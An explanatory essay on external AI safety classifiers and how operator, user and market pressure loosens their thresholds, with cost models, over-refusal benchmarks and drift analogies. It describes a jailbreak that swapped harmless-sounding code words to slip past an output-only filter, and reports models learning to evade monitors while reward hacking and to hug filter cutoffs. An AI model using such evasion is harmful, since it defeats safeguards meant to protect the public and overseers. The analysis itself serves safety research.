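# How operator and commercial pressure loosens external AI safety filters

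## What an external safety filter is and which settings people can change

An external safety filter is a system, separate from an AI model, that checks what users send to the model or what the model writes back, and blocks or reroutes what it scores as dangerous. It is usually a classifier, a second and often smaller model whose main output is a score for how likely a text is to be harmful. Developers add filters because users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer what it was trained to refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic reported that one of the company's models blocked 14% of a set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts on its own, and over 95% with filters on its input and output.

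The idea is older than chatbots. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a "shield" that either limits a learning agent to safe actions before it chooses or replaces an unsafe choice afterwards. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues did something similar with text at the AI safety lab Redwood Research. One model continued short stories, and a separate classifier rejected continuations in which a character got hurt. The filters on today's commercial models have much the same layout, but they screen for content about weapons and hacking instead.

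### One request, from prompt to answer

If a user asks a chatbot how a certain toxin damages cells, the filter scores the question before the model answers. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) describes a simple version of this step, in which a guard model writes a short assessment of the query and a fixed rule converts the assessment into a label (safe, unsafe or controversial) and a risk category. On Claude Fable 5, the public, filtered version of a more capable Anthropic model, the check covers everything the model reads, including files and web search results. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger the filter, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

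If the question passes the filter, the model starts to answer but may still decide to refuse. Such a refusal is separate from a filter block, though the two can look the same from outside. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, tell developers that both return the status "refusal" and that a separate field names the classifier responsible. Complaints about over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, can concern either the model's own refusals or filter blocks.

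An output check runs while the answer appears. In Sharma and colleagues' design, the classifier estimates after every token (a word or piece of a word) how likely the *whole* answer is to turn out harmful, and the stream stops once that estimate passes a set value. Checking input and output separately leaves a gap. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found attackers who told the model to write "food flavorings" wherever it meant a chemical reagent, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that checked only the answer. The paper's newer filter scores the answer together with the question.

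When the filter is triggered, the system can refuse, cut the answer off partway, or use a fallback, which means sending the blocked request to a less capable model. On Fable 5, the fallback is an older or weaker Claude model, and the user sees a notice that the model has changed. Businesses that use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API have to turn on the fallback themselves; otherwise their users get a refusal.

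### Why training the model leaves the filter alone

Training adjusts a model by gradients. For each of the model's parameters, the computer works out which direction of change would reduce a penalty called the loss, and shifts the parameter a little that way. In symbols,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. The filter's parameters are not part of θ, so this update never touches them. If the filter's score does not appear in L either, the training run also carries no information about which wordings score low, and nothing pushes the model towards those wordings.

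The more valuable protection is that the model isn't pushed towards low-scoring wordings, because there is evidence of what happens when it is. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) covers experiments in which researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor caught it reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the grading to collect reward. The model kept reward hacking and learned to respond in ways that made the monitor less accurate. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2025) similarly argue that when a deployed model has been trained to avoid being blocked by a filter, its answers tend to cluster just on the permitted side of the cutoff, where the classifier is most likely to wrongly block or wrongly permit them.

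An online essay, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, gives a numerical example of why it helps to keep a detector out of training. Suppose 10 of every 100 models come out of training aligned (with the aims their developers intended), and a test passes 90% of the aligned ones and fails 90% of the rest. If developers run the test only after training and discard the models that fail, nine aligned and nine misaligned models remain, so each has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they include the test in the training loss instead, the chance stays near 10%, by the essay's own guess, because a small adjustment is enough to get a misaligned model past the test. The example concerns tests of whole models, but the same reasoning applies to a filter, whose score is more informative if nobody has optimised against it.

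This doesn't always hold. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to that essay, argues that some measures of good behaviour should be used in training and others held back. Ball and Haupt themselves used a filter's score in training, rewarding answers that scored far from the cutoff on *either* side, and the answers' judged harmfulness fell in all four models they tried. The model and the filter aren't always fully separate, either. The first stage of Cunningham and colleagues' system is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations. Training the model can therefore change the numbers that go into the formula, even though the formula stays the same.

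Still, for a filter outside the loss the protection against gradients is real. It does nothing about the people who hold the settings.

### What people can still change

The most obvious setting is the threshold, the score above which the filter blocks. Lowering it makes the filter stricter. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within caps on wrongly blocked requests. For instance, the share of requests wrongly blocked could rise by at most half a percentage point on a public collection of multi-turn chatbot conversations. People chose these caps, which limited the share of attacks the classifiers could catch.

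Besides the threshold, a filter depends on written rules. Anthropic's filters start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post announcing the method, recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. A language model writes thousands of sample exchanges for each category, and the classifier learns the rules from those. Small choices about training data also affect how strict a filter is. When the people labelling stories for Ziegler and colleagues marked one "Unsure", the team trained the classifier to treat it as injurious. Treating those stories as non-injurious would have produced a laxer filter from the same definition of injury.

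Maintainers (the people who set, retrain or switch off a filter, or exempt users from it) also decide which topics it covers. For Fable 5, these are offensive hacking, a large part of biology, attempts to copy the model or extract its reasoning, and a narrow set of AI development tasks. They decide what happens when the filter triggers. It can lead to refusal or fallback, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions other responses, such as adding instructions that steer the model's answer, warning users or closing accounts. Maintainers also decide who is exempt. Under verified access, vetted users get a less restrictive filter while everyone else's stays the same. Anthropic runs such a programme for security professionals on its Opus models.

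Besides turning a filter off, people can set how much traffic it checks. To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues had the lightweight probe screen every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to the stronger classifier. A single number controls what share is passed on.

Some of this work can be automated. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) treats four optional lines of instruction and three filter modes as adjustable settings, and has a program search for the best combination. To rank the combinations, the program needs weights for safety and helpfulness, which the researchers picked by hand in that experiment.

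### False positives, misses and the curve between them

A filter can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a harmless request that it blocks, and a miss is a harmful request that it lets through. The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that it blocks, so a catch rate of 90% means that one harmful request in ten is a miss. Write t for the score and τ for the threshold, and suppose the filter blocks whenever t ≥ τ. Then

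$$\text{catch rate} = P(t \ge \tau \mid \text{harmful}), \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = P(t \ge \tau \mid \text{harmless})$$

Raising the threshold τ cannot increase the share of harmful texts flagged or the share of harmless texts flagged. In practice it lowers both, because harmful and harmless texts overlap in their scores. Plotting one rate against the other for every possible τ gives a curve that describes the classifier, and choosing a threshold means choosing a point on that curve.

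Ziegler and colleagues set a very strict threshold for their final classifier, which blocked any continuation that scored above roughly 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. It missed 2 of 2,447 injurious continuations and rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. That was tolerable because the story generator could try again, and human raters found the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones. The same false-positive rate would be unacceptable in a chatbot, because a user whose question about toxins is refused has no such remedy.

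Ball and Haupt define the best threshold as the score at which blocking and passing a request are equally good. In the simplest case, if a miss causes a loss of H, a false positive causes a loss of C, and p is the chance that a request with that score is harmful, the threshold belongs where pH = (1 − p)C. When the possible harm is a biological weapon, H is enormous, so the filter should block many requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin. A fallback lowers C, which justifies a stricter threshold than outright refusal would. The classifier can estimate p, but not H or C. Anyone who convinces the maintainers that false positives do more damage than they thought gives them a reason to raise the threshold.

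A better classifier can also catch more harmful content without wrongly flagging more harmless content. Sharma and colleagues held the false-positive rate fixed and found that larger classifiers with more training data generally caught more. Cunningham and colleagues set two filters to the same refusal rate on a public set of conversations and paid people to attack them. Serious attacks succeeded 13 times in 695,000 attempts against the older design and twice in 226,000 against the newer one, which scores the question and answer together. Two is a small count, but the difference suggests a better classifier rather than a stricter setting. The newer design also cost about 50% more to run.

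### Why a rare harm makes for many wrong blocks

Suppose a hypothetical service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 100,000, or 100 in total, are harmful. A filter with a 90% catch rate blocks 90 of them. This example uses two false-positive rates, 0.38% and 0.05%, taken from Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 filters. Anthropic measured them in different ways, so they serve here only as rough figures.

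| Per day | 0.38% false positives | 0.05% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | about 38,000 | about 5,000 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 90 | 90 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful share of all blocks | about 1 in 423 | about 1 in 57 |

Even the better filter is wrong in the great majority of its blocks, because harmful requests are so rare, not because the classifier is bad. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, the same 0.38% filter would block 9,000 harmful requests alongside its 38,000 harmless ones, and about 19% of its blocks would be correct. The average also hides differences between users. Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in false positives was more noticeable on chemistry questions.

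The table assumes that the catch rate stays at 90% in both columns, which is the hard part to verify. If the maintainers had cut wrong blocks from 38,000 to 5,000 by raising the threshold, and the catch rate had dropped to 60%, misses would have risen from 10 a day to 40. Users would notice the same improvement either way, because people report wrongly blocked requests but hardly anyone reports a harmful answer they wanted.

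### Loosening, erosion and refinement

Loosening is any change that lets more requests through, whatever its effect on the catch rate. Refinement is a change that reduces false positives without lowering the catch rate. Erosion is loosening that lowers the catch rate when nobody has judged the lower rate acceptable. In an honest trade, the maintainers know the filter will miss more and decide the gain is worth it, so the change isn't erosion even if other people think the decision is wrong.

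Telling these apart requires measuring the catch rate before and after the change on the same test requests, but this comparison can mislead. If the maintainers rewrite the rules so that some kind of request no longer counts as harmful, the measured catch rate can stay level while the filter lets through more of what it used to block. The measurement can also share the filter's faults. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* uses one classifier both to block content and to grade the result, and acknowledges that any blind spot would then appear in both.

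Users, customers and rivals all give maintainers reasons to let more through the filter. The question is when this reduces protection and when it only removes mistakes, and whether any institution can stop a loss of protection from passing as a correction. One view is that maintainers subject the filter to the same pressure that keeping it out of training was meant to remove. Another is that loosening mostly corrects mistakes, since early filters block far too much and better classifiers make it possible to block less. A third is that competition limits how strict a filter can be, because customers will leave a developer whose filter is much stricter than its rivals'. A fourth view, opposed to the other three, is that scandal, law and liability push filters towards blocking more.

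## The view that maintainers pass on the pressure the filter was meant to escape

Keeping a filter out of the training loss means that no gradient rewards the model for finding wordings that score low. But users still dislike being blocked, and customers still want a product that answers. On this view, keeping the filter out of training only redirects that pressure to the maintainers. Over a year of updates, each made for a decent reason, they can open the same gaps that a training run might have found in a day.

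This can happen even when everyone involved is careful and honest. The argument assumes only that maintainers hear about false positives much sooner than about misses, and that they adjust the filter in response to what they hear.

### From a complaint to a changed filter

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot about a dangerous drug interaction and the filter blocks the question. She complains, rewords it, or takes it to another product. The company logs the complaint or the abandoned session, which feeds into a metric such as blocks per thousand conversations. When the metric looks bad, a manager asks the filter team to improve it. The team raises the threshold, rewrites a rule, or adds questions like the nurse's to the harmless training examples, then releases the new version. The metric improves, and the manager judges the next release against the new figure.

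Each false positive is noticed almost at once. Outside testers were counting Claude Fable 5's fallbacks before the model was on sale. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to an older model on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly on science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one of which counted every refusal as a failure. A strict filter thus lowers a public score that customers read. When maintainers loosen a filter, they can measure the benefit just as quickly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports a drop of about 85% in biology-related fallbacks in the company's own testing.

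Maintainers hear about false positives from users, but somebody has to look for misses, because people who get harmful answers rarely complain. The filter gave each missed request a low score, so it doesn't stand out in the log. Any resulting harm may come months later and in another country, and an investigator would have to connect it to one conversation and rule out textbooks and search engines as the source. Some misses do come to light, because researchers publish jailbreaks and companies pay people to look for them. Maintainers probably also learn of misses sooner in hacking than in biology, since an attack on a computer network leaves traces on the victim's machines.

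### How a hidden cost moves the threshold

The size of the resulting bias follows from the cost-minimising rule given earlier: block whenever pH > (1 − p)C, with p the chance of harm, and H and C the costs of a miss and a false positive. Let π be the share of all requests that are harmful. Let Λ be the likelihood ratio of a score, meaning how many times more common that score is among harmful requests than among harmless ones. Bayes' rule connects them:

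$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \Lambda \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Substituting this into the blocking rule gives a cutoff for Λ:

$$\Lambda > \frac{C}{H} \cdot \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

Now suppose the team feels only a fraction d of the cost of misses. It acts as if a miss cost dH, and the cutoff becomes

$$\Lambda > \frac{1}{d} \cdot \frac{C}{H} \cdot \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

At d = 0.1, the filter blocks a request only if the ratio of its score's likelihood among harmful requests to its likelihood among harmless ones is ten times as high as previously required. The value of d can be small because most of the harm falls on people outside the company, or because much of it is never traced back to the filter. If a company would bear half the harm from the misses it learns about, and learns about one in five, d is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

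Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones. Then Λ at a score s is exp(3s − 4.5), and a fraction d raises the threshold by ln(1/d)/3. Suppose also that the filter starts with a threshold of about 1.36, which catches 95% of harmful requests and is the right setting when the team feels the full cost.

| Share of miss cost the team feels (d) | Cutoff for Λ | Catch rate | False-positive rate |
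|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 95% | 8.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 92% | 5.6% |
| 0.1 | 6.5 | 81% | 1.7% |
| 0.01 | 65 | 54% | 0.2% |

At d = 0.1, misses rise from 5% of harmful requests to 19%, while the false-positive rate falls by four fifths. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, a cutoff of 0.65 implies that a miss is about 155,000 times as bad as a false positive. On a service with 10 million requests a day, moving from d = 1 to d = 0.1 avoids about 708,000 false positives and lets through 14 more harmful requests. Those 14 misses are as bad as some 2.2 million false positives, so the change does about three times as much damage as it prevents. The team sees a clear gain because it feels only a tenth of the damage from the misses.

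Real scores don't fit normal curves this neatly, and nobody has measured d at an AI company. But even without normal curves, the error runs in the same direction whenever higher scores mean a higher likelihood ratio. It would reverse if d were above 1, which could happen at a company so afraid of scandal that it gives misses more weight than their harm warrants.

A better classifier can hide the bias. If the two distributions are four standard deviations apart and the costs are unchanged, a team that feels the full cost of misses would catch about 98% of harmful requests and block 2.9% of harmless ones. A team at d = 0.1 would catch about 94% and block 0.7%. Compared with the old filter at its proper setting (95% and 8.8%), the second team's filter has less than a tenth of the false positives and nearly the same catch rate. Most people would call that a success, and users would be delighted,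 even though the team has used the entire improvement to reduce false positives.

Teams don't always write down H and C. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes searching thresholds in steps of 0.01 for the combination with the best macro-F1, a score that averages the filter's performance on harmful and harmless prompts. The search raised macro-F1 from 0.935 to 0.951. The system answered fewer harmful prompts without refusing more harmless ones, so the new thresholds were better on that dataset. The researchers measured this result on the same data they used to pick the thresholds, although they also ran a preliminary check on held-out prompts. But macro-F1 doesn't account for how bad a miss is, so a team that picks thresholds this way lets the formula and the mix of test prompts determine how much a miss counts relative to a false positive.

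### Why "no incident so far" is weak evidence

A team that has loosened its filter will watch for trouble, and usually there won't be any. How reassuring is that? Suppose each attempt at misuse has the same chance h of ending in harm, independently of the others. The chance of no harm in n attempts is (1 − h)ⁿ. The highest value of h that a clean record leaves standing, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

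$$(1-h)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30 attempts without harm, the true rate could still be 10%. After 300 it could still be 1%.

The number n counts only misuse attempts, so harmless questions about homework or recipes don't increase it. It may grow quickly for petty misuse, but the filters with the widest safety margins guard against people with the skill, equipment and intent to build a weapon, and there may be only a handful of them a year. A clean record also covers only the harms the maintainers would have heard about. If they would hear of one harm in ten, the bound rises to 30/n.

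A quiet period is also weak evidence that a filter's setting is good. In the worked example, the strict filter misses 5% of harmful requests and the loose one misses 19%. If 100 serious attempts reach the filter in a year and one miss in 50 leads to harm, the strict filter has about a 90% chance of a year without harm, and the loose filter about 68%. Someone who started with even odds on which filter was running should, after a quiet year, put the chance that it was the strict one at 57%.

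Small pre-release tests have the same problem. Ten releases that each raise the miss rate by a relative 15% take it from 5% to 20%. In a test of a hundred prompts, the first release would raise the number of misses from 5 to about 6, which an engineer would reasonably put down to chance. A team that compares each version only with the one before could approve all ten. Comparing every version with the original, on the same prompts, would expose the trend.

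### Retraining on the blocks that users dispute

Users' complaints can also change what the classifier learns. A natural way to fix false positives is to collect the blocks that users dispute, have reviewers label them, and train the filter on the results. The filter can become biased toward allowing content even if every label is correct, because innocent people dispute blocks more often than guilty people do.

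In a hypothetical case, a type of request is harmful 1 time in 100. Blocked users with innocent requests dispute the decision 10% of the time, but those with harmful requests do so only 1% of the time, since they would rather not invite a review. Among the disputed blocks, harmful requests are then outnumbered 990 to 1 instead of 99 to 1. A classifier trained on this sample will underestimate the odds of harm by a factor of ten, which has the same effect on blocking as setting d to 0.1. Here the bias comes from how the sample was drawn, not from anyone undervaluing a miss. The sample also can't include misses, because the filter never blocked them. Labelling a random sample of blocked and permitted requests would avoid most of the bias, but it costs more, and with harmful requests as rare as 1 in 100,000, a random sample of permitted ones would contain almost none.

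People who correct a filter this way may also overrate the result. In *Promptimizer* (2025), participants built personal filters for online comments and refined them by picking out mistakes. They often felt that their filters had improved, though measured performance was similar before and after. The test set held only 100 comments, so it could have missed a real gain, and the participants may have fixed the errors that mattered most to them. That is fine for a personal filter, but the people a weapons filter protects aren't the people who dispute its blocks.

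### A case where somebody counted

The closest thing to a measurement of this loop comes from computer security. Companies run detection rules over their computers' logs to flag activity that looks like an attack. When harmless software keeps triggering a rule, a maintainer adds an exclusion so that the rule ignores that software. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of such rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up ignoring more than they had at the start. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after being added.

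False alarms seem to have driven the changes. Terms such as "false positive" or "noisy" appeared in 31% of the maintainers' notes on narrowing a rule, where the notes could be matched, and in 3% of their notes on unrelated revisions. The maintainers also showed no sign of considering how much protection an exclusion might remove. They were no quicker to remove an exclusion from a rule that was the collection's only cover for an attack technique than from a rule whose technique was also covered by others.

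Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest an explanation, which they did not test. An alert prompts someone to look at a rule again, and an exclusion stops the alert, so it removes the evidence that might have led someone to reverse it. In one rule meant to catch ransomware, a maintainer exempted everything in the "Program Files" folder and left a comment telling users to replace the folder with the specific programs they needed. The exemption stayed unchanged for three and a half years, and everyone who copied the rule copied the exemption too.

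These findings may carry over only partly to AI filters. The study covered a shared collection of rules, observed no attackers, and could not determine which exclusions were mistakes. Its automatic method for spotting exclusions was right in about 83% of the cases that its one human rater could decide. An exclusion in a rule file stays until someone deletes it, whereas a team that retrains a classifier from a fresh set of written rules may remove old exceptions without trying. Exemptions for particular customers, and categories that maintainers have removed from the list of forbidden content, look much more like the SigmaHQ case, because the filter no longer blocks those requests and so no one is reminded that the exemption exists.

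### Drift in older industries

Safety researchers described this pattern long before chatbots existed. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes everyday work as moving within three limits: bankruptcy, unbearable workload, and unsafe work. Managers push work away from the first limit, and tired workers push it away from the second. People try small variations in how they do the job, and those that save money or effort tend to stick. Work therefore drifts towards the safety limit, which is the only one people don't feel pressure from every day.

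His account of layered protection applies to filters. Where several defences overlap, breaching one has no immediate visible effect, so under cost pressure the defences are likely to weaken together. He pointed to the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, where people working separately on loading, passenger numbers, schedules and docking had each saved a little time or money, and none could see the combined effect. An AI company has a filter, a model trained to refuse, and staff who close abusive accounts. The filter team can reasonably assume that the model will refuse most of what the filter lets through, and the people training the model can assume the same of the filter.

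The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 and attributed it to what she called the normalisation of deviance. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises her account. Engineers had recorded erosion in the seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. The managers who approved the last flight sincerely believed that it was safe. In the calculation described above, a team weighs misses against false positives and gets the weights wrong. Vaughan's account doesn't require anyone to weigh anything, because the organisation has already shaped what people regard as normal. Both accounts predict that a filter will drift in much the same way, but they call for different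 remedies. Charging a company for its misses corrects the calculation, but does less for a team that doesn't believe its filter misses anything.

Few writers on AI have applied this argument to filters. Barkett and colleagues apply it to AI companies as a whole, and say they know of no earlier sustained attempt to do so. Willison (2025) highlights an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies Vaughan's idea to prompt injection, in which text hidden in a document or web page hijacks a model. So far no high-profile attack has caused real economic damage, and Willison wonders whether anyone will care until one does. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that talk of an AI arms race has skewed the levels of risk AI companies treat as tolerable. None of these works is mainly about who sets a filter's threshold, so the argument about filters has to rest on the mathematics and on comparisons with other fields.

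Those comparisons have a basic weakness, which is that they draw on disasters. Rasmussen used court reports of them, and Vaughan studied one. Organisations that came just as close to an accident but never had one don't get an inquiry, so nobody knows how often drift ends badly. Barkett and colleagues concede that their cases show how drift works but not how often it leads to failure, and that the full evidence exists only after the failure. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reports that a computer model built on Rasmussen's ideas reproduces the drift, but this shows only that his assumptions are enough to produce it, not that they hold in real organisations.

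Drift is also hard to tell from learning. A company that knows little about a new danger has good reason to start with a very strict filter and relax it as evidence comes in, and from outside this looks the same as drift. Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test: if a company is learning, its rules should change when new safety information arrives, and if it is drifting, they should change when competitors act. "Deviance" also implies a norm to deviate from. NASA had one for its seals, but the first threshold on a new AI filter is closer to an informed guess, so a team that changes it may be moving closer to the right threshold.

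Rasmussen thought that people would tend to use up any extra margin, and that operating close to a *known* boundary might be safer than demanding an excessive margin that then decays unpredictably. He preferred to make the boundary visible to the people near it. Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) observes that his diagram treats an organisation rather like a point in a space, and it is far from obvious how to measure a shipping company's position in that space. Filter teams, however, can measure a catch rate on a fixed set of attacks whenever they choose, and doing so before every release partly makes up for the lack of complaints about missed attacks.

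### How the loop compares with gradient descent

Product teams do sometimes describe their releases as optimisation. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the models behind its social chatbots to increase user engagement. Engagement has no computable gradient, so the team used people's ratings and behaviour to estimate which changes would increase it, trained a new model to make those changes, and tested it on a share of users for a week. The team produced 15 versions in about 16 months, and 7 of the 8 versions released after the public launch raised engagement.

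In every round of this loop, human raters marked whether a response was a false refusal, and the share of false refusals on user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5%. The drop shows that the loop works well on an error raters can see, but the model itself was refusing, so the case doesn't show an external filter being loosened. Nie and colleagues also required every new model to pass automated safety checks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output) before release. A one-week trial without such checks could not be expected to reveal a rare harm that takes months to surface.

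Feedback through maintainers is slower and cruder than gradient descent. A training run can make many thousands of updates, each adjusting every parameter in a calculated direction, while maintainers make perhaps a dozen changes a year based on feedback as vague as "too many blocks in biology". They are unlikely to stumble on the odd phrasing that fools a classifier, but a model trained against the classifier can learn to produce it. The two kinds of pressure therefore do different damage. When maintainers raise the threshold, the score still means what it did before, so they can restore the old protection by lowering the threshold again. When training has taught a model to write harmful answers that score low, lowering the threshold mostly blocks harmless ones. The claim that placing the filter outside *only* reroutes the pressure therefore goes too far here. It fits better when maintainers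 retrain the classifier on disputed blocks, because retraining changes how it scores answers.

Maintainers can also refuse to pass on the pressure. Anthropic gave the later Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin on hacking than it might have, citing the model's greater ability in that field. It accepted that the filter would keep blocking some harmless work, though it also said that the new filter produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. This is the company's own account, but an optimiser could not have made or explained that decision, because it follows whatever loss it has. A maintainer can notice that the metric omits something and overrule it.

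But the ability to give reasons doesn't always lead to caution. The SigmaHQ maintainers had reasons too, and often wrote them down. Maintainers can also make much larger changes in one step than a gradient update, which adjusts each parameter only slightly. They can exempt a whole category of requests in an afternoon, and the one who exempted "Program Files" did so in a single revision.

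## The view that loosening mostly corrects mistakes

A team that builds a filter before release has to guess what people will ask. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs on exchanges written by a language model, along with harmless examples from contractors, and used no customer conversations as harmless examples. That data is bound to miss much of what nurses, chemists and security staff ask at work. An update can undo a wrong block but can't recall an answer that helped someone build a weapon, so the team has good reason to start strict. On this view, most of a new filter's errors are therefore false positives, users find them first, and most later loosening corrects them.

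Maintainers hear far more about false positives than about misses, but false positives are far more common. Complaints also give the team information it lacks. Sharma and colleagues found that a filter's written rules must list *permitted* content as well as forbidden content, or the filter will block too much. A complaint can reveal a permitted category that nobody thought to list. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

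However, complaints alone can't show that a type of question is safe to allow. In the worked example from the previous section, a miss was about 155,000 times as bad as a false positive, so blocking is worthwhile if more than about 1 in 155,000 requests of that type are harmful. By the 3/n rule, reviewers would need to see about 465,000 such requests without a harmful one before they could rule out a rate that high. The decision usually depends on the content of the answer. A warning about two common medicines gives a poisoner little that the package leaflet doesn't, so a miss does little harm whoever asks. But a miss on a question about growing a dangerous virus is still very harmful, even if a thousand honest virologists complain.

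### What a wrong block costs

Defensive security work is especially exposed to mistaken blocks, because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. In a personal blog post, *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), paddo recalls that people responding to the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found that filters couldn't tell them from attackers. The post also mentions a user who found Fable unusable for writing rules that detect intrusions. These are anecdotes, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a measurement. The company sampled hacking-related traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. These figures don't measure how much harm each interruption would do, and an hour's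 delay matters much more during a break-in than during routine patching.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called the range of biology questions that sent Fable 5 users to an older model "sometimes comically" broad. A scientist sent to the older model still gets an answer, only a worse one. That can matter on hard problems, and filters lowered Fable 5.1's score by about five points on a benchmark that, by paddo's reading, contains no hacking tasks.

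A weakness of the cost rule is that it treats every false positive as equally harmful. A doctor treating a poisoned patient may need an answer within minutes, whereas a student asking the same question for an essay has time to look it up elsewhere. Verified access for hospitals could account for this difference, which a single threshold can't.

Another worry is that people will stop trusting a filter that keeps blocking them for no reason, and will switch to a tool without one. Whether this endangers anyone else depends on who leaves. A chemist switching to an unfiltered model doesn't make a chemical attack more likely. If a would-be attacker switches and the unfiltered model is weaker, the filter has still achieved something, because the attacker is limited to what that model can do. The departures of innocent users are therefore mainly a loss to those users and to the company. Block rates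 don't measure that loss, so a company would have to survey users, or track how many stay after a wrong block compared with similar users who never had one.

### Refusals by the model and blocks by the filter

Researchers first studied over-refusal mainly in models, not filters. XSTest, an early test set, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Many of the safe prompts use an alarming word innocently, as when a programmer asks how to "kill" a computer process. OR-Bench, another test set, covered 32 models. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a refusal benchmark for biological risks, summarizes OR-Bench as finding that models that blocked more toxic prompts also rejected more harmless ones. But over-refusal may not be an unavoidable result of caution. *BioTIER* also cites FalseReject, a later benchmark and training set in which teaching models to reason about requests in a structured way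 reduced over-refusal without making them less safe.

The same prompts can test a model or a filter, and the results mean different things. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) runs XSTest's safe prompts through a model and counts the refusals. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) uses XSTest to test a filter called Arbiter, which wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 4.0% for a newer filter on a test of the same kind. On 250 prompts, that is 10 errors instead of 12.

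*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) makes it possible to separate the two sources. It counts a harmless prompt as falsely refused whenever the user gets no answer, and compares a model on its own with the same model under various safeguards.

| Harmless prompts that got no answer | 100 prompts matched to harmful ones | 400 OR-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8% | 16% |
| Model with a filter | 26% | 35% |
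| Model with an added instruction that encourages refusal | 39% | 86% |

The filter raised the refusal rate by 18 percentage points on one set and 19 on the other. The added instruction raised it more, although it can't block anything itself and only makes the model refuse more. A company that looked only at total refusals might loosen a filter to fix a problem caused by its own instructions to the model.

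OR-Bench's prompts are meant to look dangerous, and most real requests don't, so a 35% refusal rate on it doesn't mean that a third of ordinary users would get no answer. Results for the same filter can also differ between benchmarks. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the filter ShieldGemma produced no false positives on harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection. *TRACE* (2026), which compares 18 filters, lists the ShieldGemma models among those that block far too much. Both results may be right, because a filter that ignores prompt injection altogether would also score perfectly on the first test.

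*Safety Reconstructed* offers some support for the idea that filters make correctable mistakes. A filter called Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, so it was apparently reacting more to the words than to the request. Those errors are not a deliberate safety margin, and a filter trained to use context could avoid them without missing more attacks.

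On Fable 5.1, the filter probably causes most of the over-refusal in the areas it covers. With the production filters off, the model refused none of the harmless prompts in Anthropic's test of 16 sensitive subject areas. It refused 0.34% of them with the standing instructions it gets on Anthropic's website.

### Three versions of one filter

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters trained from written rules, are a well-documented case of filters that started too strict. The company paid people to attack a prototype. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

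The team then built an improved version, with rules about chemical weapons. It raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. The increase in refusals amounts to about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant.

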